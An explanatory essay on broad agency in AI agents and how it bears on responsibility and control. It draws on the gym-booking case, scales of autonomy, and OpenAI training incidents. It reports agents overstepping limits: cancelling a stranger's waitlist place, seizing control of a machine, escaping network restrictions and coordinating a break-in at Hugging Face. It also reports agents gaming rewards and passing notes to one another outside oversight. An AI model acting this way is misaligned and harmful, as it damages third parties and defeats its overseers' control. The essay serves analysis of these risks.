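# Broad agency in AI systems: what it is, and what it does to responsibility and control

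## Delegation, AI agents and the conditions of responsibility

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account. The person or organisation that gives it the goal is the delegator. Some delegators specify nearly everything in advance, while others name only a result and let the agent decide how to reach it, how long to keep trying and what to access or change along the way. An agent with that much discretion has broad agency. This matters to ethics and law because people ordinarily hold one another responsible for what they chose and could foresee, and a delegator who names only a result has not chosen most of the steps.

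In April 2026 Andrew Bird, a Melbourne man who runs an AI document company, asked an AI agent to book his pilates classes, which often sold out. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of a BBC report, he was using OpenClaw, a program that lets people send tasks to an AI model over WhatsApp. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent got round the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. Bird then asked whether it could also move him up the waiting list for a class. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent replied that it had "tested" a cancellation on the person at the top of the list, that the booking system had accepted it, and that Bird had moved from fourth place to third. Bird asked the agent to put the person back on the list, but it could not. He then had it write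 a warning about the security flaw.

The story rests on Bird's own account and on agent messages that ABC News quoted in August. Some online readers doubted it because he sells AI products, and he has since deleted his blog post about it without explaining why. Some reports say the stranger lost a place in the class, but the messages concern the waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, issued advice the day after the ABC report. It described the removal as something the user "didn't explicitly approve" and the agent could not reverse.

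Suppose Bird had made a narrower request, asking the agent to renew his Tuesday booking on the first of each month through the gym's ordinary booking page. The payment might still have failed, or the agent might have renewed the wrong class, but Bird could have listed most of the likely mistakes beforehand. Cancelling a stranger's place would not have been among them, because he would have specified the action, the means and the date himself. With the waiting list, he specified an outcome and the agent chose the means. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports the same division of labour in dozens of AI security breaches, most of them far more serious than the loss of a place on a waiting list.

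### What an AI agent is, and who stands around it

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how additional software turns a model into an agent. Software called a harness translates the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. Other software connects the model to particular tools and services. The system runs in a loop, with the model planning each step after it receives the result of the last. Reid and colleagues treat this loop as the defining feature of an agent because it allows the system to detect that one approach has failed and try another.

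The published accounts of the gym case do not include a full log, but such a run would go roughly as follows. The model receives Bird's question about the waiting list and a description of the available tools. It sends a request to the booking system's API, the interface through which other programs send the system instructions. The reply shows who is on the list, or which commands the system accepts. The model then outputs a command to cancel someone else's reservation. The system should check whether the sender has the right to do that, but it does not, so it cancels the reservation and returns the result to the model, which reports success to Bird. He sees his question and the final report. Nothing in between requires his attention unless he has set the agent to stop and ask him at some point.

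Drafting an email with a chatbot is different. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm done by AI agents, describes the causal chain in this case as short and transparent: the user types a prompt, the model produces text, and the user decides whether to send it to anyone else.

Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" and "choose" to describe patterns of behaviour, meaning output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. They say this does not imply human-like understanding, intent or moral agency. This usage is enough to describe what happened at the gym, but it leaves open whether an AI system could ever deserve blame.

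Using an agent involves several parties. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a product or service, and the user gives it work. A bystander, such as the person at the head of the waiting list, has agreed to nothing and may not know that an agent is involved. In the gym case, Anthropic was the developer and Bird was the user. The deployer is harder to identify. Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, but Bird ran it himself, so he did part of the job that a company selling a ready-made booking assistant would have done.

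When one person acts for another, the law has traditionally dealt with those two people and whoever they deal with. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent also involves a developer, who sets what the agent can do, builds in safeguards and writes standing instructions that apply to every request. Those choices can decide a case like Bird's. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually reject this sort of behaviour. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds that the cloud provider hosting a model might also share responsibility. In the gym case, the list would also have to include the maker of the booking software, who had no dealings with the agent.

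### Four senses of responsibility

Who was responsible for the stranger's lost place? The answer depends on which of four things the question is about.

Asking who is responsible may mean asking what caused the outcome. In this sense a burst pipe is responsible for a flood, though no one blames it. Andrew Kay, an engineer at the security firm Illumio, gave Information Age three causes of the stranger's removal: the user's goal started it, the AI's autonomy sped it up, and the software's broken authorisation allowed it. If any one of these had been absent, the stranger would probably have kept the place. Because many things can be causally responsible for the same outcome, identifying them seldom settles a dispute.

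The conditions for blameworthiness are harder to meet. A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame for an act or an outcome, so that resentment or punishment would be fitting. Bird says he never meant to cancel anyone's place. If so, he could be blamed at most for carelessness, such as asking a second favour of an agent that had just told him how it got round the gym's rules. The makers of the booking software may be more to blame, because they let one customer cancel another's reservation. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that fragile infrastructure of this kind was the "real risk". It is also possible that nobody meets the conditions for blame even though the harm seems to call for it, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

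Someone may also be answerable, meaning that they owe an explanation whether or not they deserve blame. If the displaced customer rings the gym to ask why their name has vanished from the list, the manager owes them an answer, even if the manager did nothing wrong and is just as puzzled. Bird owes them one too. He partly met that obligation by warning the people in charge of the system about the flaw, but there is no report that the customer ever heard from him.

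Liability, finally, is a legal duty to compensate or be penalised, and it can arise without blameworthiness. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to assign legal responsibility for AI systems much as the law has done for dogs and their owners. In one of the cases, a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise businesses told employers that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, but under the proposal the city would still have to correct the mistake and compensate anyone it harmed. A place on a pilates waiting list is hardly worth a lawsuit, but if the agent had cancelled a stranger's hospital appointment, a court might well have had to decide whether Bird, Anthropic or the software company should pay. It could have ordered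 one of them to pay without finding that anyone had behaved badly.

So when something goes wrong, the agent's command can be one of the causes, while a careless software company is the most likely target of blame, a gym manager owes an explanation, and another party has to pay. Someone can also deserve blame when no harm occurs. If Bird had told the agent to remove someone from the list and the system had rejected the request, he would have deserved criticism for trying, but there would have been nothing to compensate.

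### Control and knowledge

Of the four, blameworthiness has the most demanding conditions, and the standard account of them goes back to Aristotle. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that people praise and blame voluntary actions, but pardon involuntary ones and sometimes pity the person who did them. He thought force or ignorance could make an action involuntary. Force means that something outside the person causes the movement and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. Ignorance means not knowing the particulars of the action, such as what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument or to what effect. One of his examples is a man who set off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked. Aristotle also considered sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do that for its own sake, but he counted it as closer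 to voluntary action because the sailors moved their own limbs and could choose whether to do so.

Modern philosophers have turned the two excuses into two requirements. The control condition is that a responsible party had suitable control over what happened. The knowledge condition is that the party knew, or should have known, what might happen. Each can fail while the other holds. A driver whose well-maintained brakes give out on a hill may know exactly what is about to happen and be unable to prevent it. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial has full control of the syringe and no idea what is in it. Most people would excuse both, for different reasons. (Both conditions also presuppose that the party contributed to the harm and is the kind of being that can be blamed at all.)

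The phrase "should have known" matters because without it, anyone could escape blame by deliberately avoiding the facts. Aristotle noted that lawmakers punish people for ignorance that comes from negligence, because those people could have been careful. The condition does not require foresight of every detail. Someone who drives through a village at twice the speed limit can be responsible for hitting a child without having pictured that particular child, because they should have known that someone might step off the kerb.

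### Tracing responsibility back

Hardly anyone excuses a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian, even though he seems to meet neither condition at the moment of the crash. His reactions are too slow for him to stop, and he may not even have seen the pedestrian. Judged by that moment alone, he resembles the driver whose brakes failed. The usual explanation is that his responsibility traces back to an earlier choice. Some hours before, while sober, he decided to drink, knowing that he had the car with him and that drunk drivers hit people. At that point he had control and knew enough to be responsible for the crash. Aristotle reasons in much the same way about a law that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk: the offender could have avoided getting drunk, and the drunkenness caused his ignorance.

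Tracing works only if the earlier choice itself meets the two conditions. If someone spiked the driver's lemonade, the driver never chose to become dangerous, and the blame passes to whoever spiked it. The link between the choice and the harm also matters. A harder case is a man who drinks at home, planning to stay in, and is then called on to drive a badly injured neighbour to hospital. It is harder because, when he started drinking, he had little reason to expect to drive that night.

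### Delegating to a person

People have long delegated tasks to others, and ordinary morality has a fairly settled view of what the person delegating remains responsible for. Suppose Bird had employed a human assistant, given her his gym login and asked her to get him into Thursday's class. He would be responsible for the aim, and having someone else carry it out would not excuse him if it were wrongful. He would also be responsible for choosing someone fit for the job, making his request clear, the access he gave her, and a reasonable amount of checking. If he learned that something had gone wrong, he would be expected to act.

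Suppose the assistant finds that she can delete strangers from the waiting list, and deletes one. The blame falls first on her, because she knew what she was doing and could have chosen not to. Bird shares in it if he told her to do whatever it took and made clear that he would not ask questions, or if he found out afterwards and was content to keep his new place on the list. If he did none of these things, most people would not blame him, though they would expect him to explain himself to the stranger and try to put matters right. He may still be legally liable, since in many legal systems an employer must pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even when the employer was not at fault.

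Bird can give a human assistant brief instructions because he can count on her to understand what he leaves out. If he asks her to get him a place in a class, she knows not to take someone else's, and he is ordinarily entitled to rely on that without saying so. He is less entitled to rely on it once he has reason to doubt her. If an employer sees his assistant get round the gym's booking limit on Monday, and she removes a stranger from the waiting list on Tuesday, he has a weak excuse if he says he trusted her to respect the rules.

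## What broad agency consists of

Neither "broad agency" nor "agent" has a settled definition. Computer scientists have used "agent" in conflicting ways since the 1970s, as Lassiter and Bent point out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and the leading AI companies still emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which concerns whether the user has to be present. Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which concerns who chooses the steps. A program that pays the same gas bill every month fits OpenAI's description well enough but barely fits Anthropic's.

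Philosophers sometimes use "broad" to describe a definition of agency. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, calls a definition broad if it admits almost anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, down to a single living cell. A narrow definition admits only beings that act on beliefs, desires and intentions. Longin is asking what counts as an agent, but responsibility for delegated work depends more on how much freedom the agent has to act. A sentry ordered not to leave a doorway is an agent even under the narrowest definition, but has hardly any such freedom.

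Latitude is the range of goals, means, time and access that an instruction and its limits leave open. An AI agent has broad agency when it has wide latitude over what it pursues, how it pursues it, or both. Time and access matter because they determine how much its choices can achieve. The opposite extreme is bounded task execution, in which the agent does a specified task with specified means, within set limits of time and access. Most real agents fall in between, and many have wide latitude in one respect and almost none in another.

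### Goals, means, time and access

A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination, and the car decides the route, the speed and when to brake. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton treat this division of work as typical of today's AI agents. People still supply most of the end goals, while the systems form the sub-goals and carry out the plans. They add that the idea of agency doesn't require this arrangement, since humans and other animals revise their ends as well as their plans.

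The line between ends and means is not always as clear as it is in the taxi example. Another of their examples is a household robot that keeps the kitchen stocked. The owner has set the goal, but the robot has to work out what the household eats and how much is enough. If it stops ordering wine because nobody has opened a bottle for a month, it is hard to say whether it has chosen a means or changed the goal. An agent given a vaguer instruction decides more of the goal itself while pursuing it.

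The two jobs also differ in how long they last. The taxi's job ends when the passenger gets out, but keeping a kitchen stocked has no end point. An agent with a standing goal can act after its owner has forgotten about it, in circumstances that did not exist when the owner gave the instruction.

Access covers the accounts, tools, money and machinery that the agent can use. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine an agent that runs continuously in the background with nobody watching, but can only send sums to a calculator. It has the widest possible latitude over time but can do very little, so they describe it as having high autonomy and low agency. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools and stops to ask the user for feedback, which they say has lower autonomy and higher agency.

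A system can also have wide latitude over means when its agency is otherwise narrow. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, considers a system that recommends videos on a site like YouTube. Its developers have fixed its goal of keeping people watching, and it can only choose what to show. But it chooses from an enormous, changing catalogue and adjusts its choices to each user. Crook rates it high on goal-directedness but only low to moderate on autonomy, because it does nothing until a user prompts it.

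### Breadth, autonomy and ability

A system can be autonomous without having broad agency. Once a game has started, a chess program chooses every move without help, but it can only move pieces on a board. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade systems from zero to five on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They give AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, three for autonomy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets the same grade when it has tools such as a web browser. But AlphaGo gets one for efficacy, two for goal complexity and one for generality, while Claude gets three, four and three.

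Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They also mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that autonomy has to do with "degrees of freedom", the range of actions open to an agent. They do not base their scale on this idea, but it is closer to latitude than their own definition is.

An agent's mandate is what someone has authorised it to do, and its ability is what it can do. A bookkeeper who gives an agent her bank login so that it can download statements has probably also enabled it to send payments. A mandate can also exceed an agent's ability, as when someone tells an agent to double their savings by Christmas. If the instruction is vague, even the delegator may not be able to say where the mandate ends. The gym's software let Andrew Bird's agent cancel a stranger's place, and his question about the waiting list neither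 authorised that nor ruled it out.

### Counting what an instruction leaves open

The wording of an instruction can greatly change an agent's latitude. Suppose the secretary of a gardening club wants an agent to arrange the annual meeting, which involves booking a room, paying for it and telling the members. The room could be in the library, the pub, the church hall or the school. The money could come from the club's account, the secretary's credit card, a collection among members or a local sponsor. The agent could tell members by email, text message, letter or a public notice on the club's website. With four options at each of three steps, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 courses of action.

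If the secretary specifies the library, the club account and email, the agent has one course of action. If she permits two options at each step, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If she forbids one option at each step (the pub, her own card and the public notice), it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If she says only that she wants the meeting arranged, it has all 64.

| Instruction | Three steps, four options each | The agent finds a fifth option at each step | Ten steps, four options each |
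|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two permitted options per step | 8 | 8 | 1,024 |
| One forbidden option per step | 27 | 64 | 59,049 |
| Bare goal | 64 | 125 | 1,048,576 |

The middle column matters most for an agent that can find its own solutions. Suppose that at each step it finds one option the secretary never considered, such as paying for the room by selling the club's spare greenhouse. The list of permitted options still leaves 8 courses, because the new options are not on it. The list of forbidden options now leaves 64, as many as the bare goal did before, because the secretary could forbid only what she had thought of. In the ten-step job, her prohibitions rule out about 94 per cent of the possible courses but leave more than 59,000.

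Counting has limits. It gives every course the same weight, although selling the greenhouse matters more than sending a letter instead of a text. It also treats the steps as independent, although choosing the church hall might rule out paying by credit card. And it assumes a fixed goal. If the secretary had asked the agent to keep the club going, it might have decided not to hold a meeting, and there would have been no agreed list of steps whose options could be multiplied.

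In the same example, the agent's mandate can be narrower than its ability. If the secretary never gives the agent her card details, it has three ways to pay and 48 possible courses. If she gives it the details and tells it not to use them, she authorises only 48 courses, but the agent can still carry out all 64, including the 16 that would disobey her.

So far the secretary has set all her limits in advance, but she could also keep some control during the work or after it. The political scientists Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet (2002) studied governments that delegate powers to independent bodies such as central banks. They called the powers delegated to such a body, minus the controls the government retains, its "zone of discretion". Suppose the secretary gives the agent the bare goal but insists on choosing how to pay. All 64 courses are still possible, but the agent alone decides only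 the room and the announcement, which can be combined in 16 ways.

Some controls limit an agent much more than others. The secretary can cancel a room if she dislikes it, but she cannot recall a letter that forty members have already opened. Requiring her approval also does little to limit the agent if she approves everything without reading it. Thatcher and Stone Sweet's subtraction is a useful way to think about delegation, but nobody can calculate the result because powers and controls have no common unit.

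### Oracles, genies and services

Writers on AI sorted systems by something like latitude well before today's agents existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided hypothetical superintelligent systems into four "castes". An oracle "does nothing but answer questions" (*Superintelligence 15*, an online reading guide to the book). A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-range aims in the world without waiting for commands. A tool is meant to be more like ordinary software, with no goals of its own.

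Bostrom's castes restrict different things. An oracle has little access, since it can affect the world only through people who read its answers. A genie has limited time, but while carrying out a command it may have as much choice of means as a sovereign, and a command like "make me rich" leaves it nearly everything to decide. The castes also have no obvious place for a system like the background calculator, which does one trivial job forever. Bostrom doubted that tools would be safe, because a powerful search for a solution can turn up a dangerous one that nobody had in mind.

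The engineer Eric Drexler disagreed with the picture of advanced AI as a single powerful agent and started instead from what AI systems were doing. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described them as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources". LessWrong's *AI Services* gives a fuller definition in which the results are also bounded, and contrasts such a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period. Drexler's 2019 report, as quoted on the EA Forum, still includes agents as one "class of service-providing products" among others.

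This comes close to bounded task execution, but Drexler's bounds apply to results, resources and time, and not to means. That omission is important because a system can respect all of the bounds while choosing its own means. Moving one customer up one waiting list was a small job by any of these measures, taking a few minutes and very little computing, but the way the agent did it caused harm.

Bostrom and Drexler described the work that people would give a system. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, discuss goals that a system might acquire in training, whatever it is later asked to do. They call a goal broadly scoped if it applies to long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and also followed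 them in French. "Follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English", so training that favours simplicity could favour the less restricted goal.

On this account, a system with a narrow mandate could have broad goals, and people could not detect those goals by reading its instructions. The InstructGPT result is weak evidence for this, since it might only show that a skill carried over from one language to another. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks have goals in this sense. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that such goals will become more common as systems improve.

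### Profiles instead of types

More recent accounts mostly replace types with profiles, which grade a system separately on each of several properties. In an early example, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI proposed four properties: the complexity of a system's goals, the complexity of its environment, its adaptability, and how far it can work without supervision. A program that plays any board game expertly operates in a more complex environment than one that plays only chess, even if the chess program is the better player. The researchers distinguished these properties from performance on any given task, although they thought better performance might make it possible to use a system as an agent.

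Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions are closely related to these, but they measure latitude unevenly. Goal complexity, for instance, concerns how hard a goal is to achieve. They compare it to the size of a maze and the number of choices at each junction, so turning off a light is simple and setting a country's interest rate is not. An agent can have a hard goal without any say in what the goal is. Winning at Go is very difficult, but AlphaGo has no choice about whether to try. Adding a constraint, such as achieving one thing without letting another happen, makes a goal more complex on their account but leaves the agent less latitude. Complexity and latitude over goals coincide only at the top of the scale, where a system generates its own goals and interprets vague ones.

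Efficacy, the effect a system can have on its surroundings, is the closest of the four to access. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it by how much the system can change and where it operates. They give three out of five both to a system with small powers in the physical world and to one with moderate powers in what they call a mediated environment, where a person has to act on the output before anything happens outside the computer. Agents that change records over the internet fit neither description well, because transferring money or deleting a file needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in the mediated environment, but concede that it can act more directly by sending commands to other software.

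Their last dimension, generality, is the number of kinds of work a system can do. It can be low even in a very powerful system. Waymo's driverless cars score two for generality, because they only drive, and four on each of the other dimensions.

Chai and Railton also favour profiles, but they begin from what a system needs in order to be an agent at all. They list seven capacities:

1. representing its environment, its own state and the actions available to it;
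2. having goals, and directing its resources towards them;
3. estimating how valuable each action is likely to be;
4. selecting an action and starting it;
5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring its progress;
6. learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened;
7. doing all of this more or less without outside control.

A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when the floor is dusty has several of these abilities to a small degree. So does a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either an agent, as long as one remembers how limited they are. Because all seven items are abilities, two copies of the same system would have the same profile even if one had permission to spend a thousand pounds and the other had to ask before spending anything. The difference would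 be found in their owners' instructions and the accounts they could use.

### Measuring latitude in working agents

Feng and colleagues make the most direct attempt to grade that second kind of fact. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, and treat it as a design decision separate from how capable the agent is. Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left for the user. To show how the levels differ, they use the same model, tools and request at each one, with the user asking for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

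At the first level, the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At the second, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work, but the user can take over any part at any time. At the third, the agent leads and treats the user as a consultant, asking which literature to explore or which sources to trust. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. At the fourth, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At the fifth, the user is an observer, who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

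Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for their own use, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea equipment. It also adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

The roles describe who decides the means while the agent is working and, to some extent, who refines the goal, but not what the agent can access. An agent that must ask before each bank transfer ranks below the unsupervised calculator on this scale, even though only the agent with bank access could empty an account. Feng and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They write that if a fourth-level agent needs only a quick approval to start earning money for itself, it is about as risky as a fifth-level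 agent that needs none.

The proposed test also makes an agent's level depend on its ability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the required score, it is placed at the fifth and highest level. If it falls short, a user joins in, at first only approving or rejecting actions, then doing more each round until the agent succeeds. The test therefore measures the least help the agent needs to do the work. It detects a rule about asking permission only if the agent stops when nobody answers. If developers meant a capable agent to consult the user, but it carries on without a reply, the test would place it at the highest level.

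Task length is the other common measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest it as a rough gauge of goal complexity, and the nonprofit METR regularly estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes about half the time. In March 2025 the figure for the best model was roughly fifty minutes, and newer models have far exceeded it. A longer task usually involves more steps, and the ten-step column in the table shows how extra steps affect the number of possible courses of action.

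But METR's figure is in human working time, so it does not show how long an agent runs. A model may finish a five-hour job in ten minutes, while the background calculator may run for a year without ever doing a task that would take a person more than a minute. The figure also measures what models can complete under test conditions, regardless of the limits a particular user has set, and it does not measure access.

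Companies that host agents can learn something about those limits from their own logs, by measuring how long an agent works before a person steps in and how often users let it proceed without asking. Unlike a benchmark, these measurements show how much latitude people grant in practice. But they can be misleading, because a three-hour run may be a slow, harmless file conversion, and a user who never interrupts may be satisfied or absent.

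Unlike the secretary in the example, who knew that there were 64 possibilities, users may not know how much latitude they are granting. Lassiter and Bent report that Shome and colleagues (2026) found that people's ideas of what an agent would do often failed to match what it did. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it, which the researchers called "prompt gambling".

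### Whether agency is a quantity at all

All of these scales assume that agency, or each of its components, is a quantity that can be measured in a system. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that this is a mistake, and that agency is something people ascribe to one another, and to things, in particular social settings. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". In some languages, such as Samoan, grammar can mark whether a speaker treats someone as the one who acted, so a researcher can observe the ascription directly. They also cite an experiment in which some people came to treat a chatbot as an agent while others using the same kind of system did not.

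Timaite and Castelle suspect that talk of "increasing agency" is convenient for AI companies. If the public sees a model as the one that acts, blame may move from the people who built and sold it to the model itself. This concern has force even without the rest of their theory. For example, the sentence "the agent deleted the records" doesn't mention whoever gave the agent permission to delete them.

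Their objection is strongest against grades for agency itself. Crook admits that the scores in a chart comparing an AI system with a bacterium and a human being are rough estimates, and it is hard to see how they could be made exact. The objection is weaker against grades for latitude, because much of latitude consists of facts about instructions and permissions. An administrator can check whether an account allows payments, or whether the software has to ask before sending an email, without deciding whether it is really an agent.

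Even so, the count of 64 depended on what someone decided to treat as one option. Emailing the members counted as a single option, although thousands of different emails were possible and some could be insulting. Another person could divide the same job into five steps and get a different total. The counts are useful for comparing two instructions for the same job when it is divided the same way for both, but they can't be used to compare agents doing different jobs.

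In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the abstract of a talk, Bryson (2026) recalls that the computer scientist Pattie Maes argued decades ago for applying the word "agent" to both animals and artificial creatures, so that researchers could discuss them together. Those specialists knew how little the word implied. Bryson is now alarmed that members of the public are giving their passwords and credit cards to systems that nobody has checked. She does not blame the word, but people are used to trusting estate agents and travel agents with keys and money, and they may extend that trust to software called an agent. A password usually opens a whole account, and the person who hands it over seldom says which parts the agent may use.

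## How a narrow task can lead to broad action

In one of OpenAI's training exercises, an agent had to write a post on a practice social media site and make the saved post's "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. The site had no setting for this. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agent explored the computer it was running on and found that its browser had far more control over the machine than the task required. It used the browser to give itself full control and then changed the time. The training system rewarded it for succeeding.

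People made only some of the decisions here, and nobody decided that an agent should take over a computer to change a timestamp. Whoever wrote the task chose the goal, a post with a particular timestamp, but didn't say what to do if the site couldn't produce it. The agent in effect treated the timestamp as essential and the site's ordinary controls as optional. It then formed a sub-goal that wasn't in the instruction, getting control of the machine, and chose its means from whatever it found there. Those means had two side effects. The computer's security settings changed, and the model probably became a little readier to do the same thing again, because rewards make similar behaviour more likely.

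### Why instructions leave gaps

A more careful instruction might have prevented this outcome, but no instruction can cover everything, partly because the person giving it does not know what the agent will come across. Someone who asks a plumber to stop a leak can't say which pipe to cut, since finding out is part of the plumber's job. Listing every exception would also take longer than doing most jobs.

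Delegation is useful because of these gaps. If the gardening club's secretary asks an agent to book the library and the library has closed for repairs, she would like it to find another room. An agent that asked her about every such problem would save her little work. But an agent that is free to find good solutions can also find bad ones. OpenAI says that developers often want a capable agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw a line against them in training. An agent asked to total ten thousand invoices should use a formula instead of adding them one by one. It should probably not copy the total from a colleague's private files, though the instruction doesn't distinguish between these shortcuts.

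A model can also break an explicit limit when another instruction conflicts with it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions told entrants to post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

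### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring system gives it a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and earning it without doing what they intended is called reward hacking. In one case from about a decade ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points and never finished the race.

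Newer examples take more skill. OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but let it run test inputs on the original to compare outputs. The agent used a flaw in this setup to reach the original and copied it into its submission, which earned a high reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes from the agent's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. The agent questioned whether the copying was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

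The developers wanted a model that could write software, and they measured whether the result matched. This measure usually works, because writing the software is the obvious way to get a match. But a stronger model may be able to find another way, so a measure that worked for a weaker model may stop working. People respond to bad measures in the same way. Call-centre staff whose bonus depends on short calls may hang up on anyone with a difficult problem.

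### Tasks that cannot be done

On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. Nobody had meant the task to be impossible. An employee would probably have told a manager that the links did not work. The agent instead tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal service from which agents could install software. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a scientific data file, used Artifactory to leave a note asking other agents to upload the file if they had it.

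Persistence can broaden what an agent does even if its goal never changes. An agent usually tries the expected methods first, so if it continues after they fail, it is increasingly left with methods the delegator did not expect. If it stops, nobody learns what it would have tried next. In the contest to train a small language model, earlier models also tried to post their results to GitHub, but they gave up when they could not get past the restrictions.

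Developers still want models to be persistent, because hard problems can look impossible for a long time. The model that got around those restrictions had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a public set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the instructions as clear. An agent could use only the intended flaw, and any other approach would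 count as a failure.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. To measure the most its models could do, it had switched off safeguards that normally limit their hacking. Some agents had enough computing budget to run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

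Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' route to its systems began well before July.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
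| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashes Artifactory; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the notes, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 10 July | An agent finds login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until the company locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
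| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and announces its involvement |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and a few agents handed out hundreds of assignments to the others.

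In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them work longer.

An unsolved task may still be solvable. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw, which would be at least 269 tasks. Unless that estimate is too high, models must have found the right flag for some of those tasks another way.

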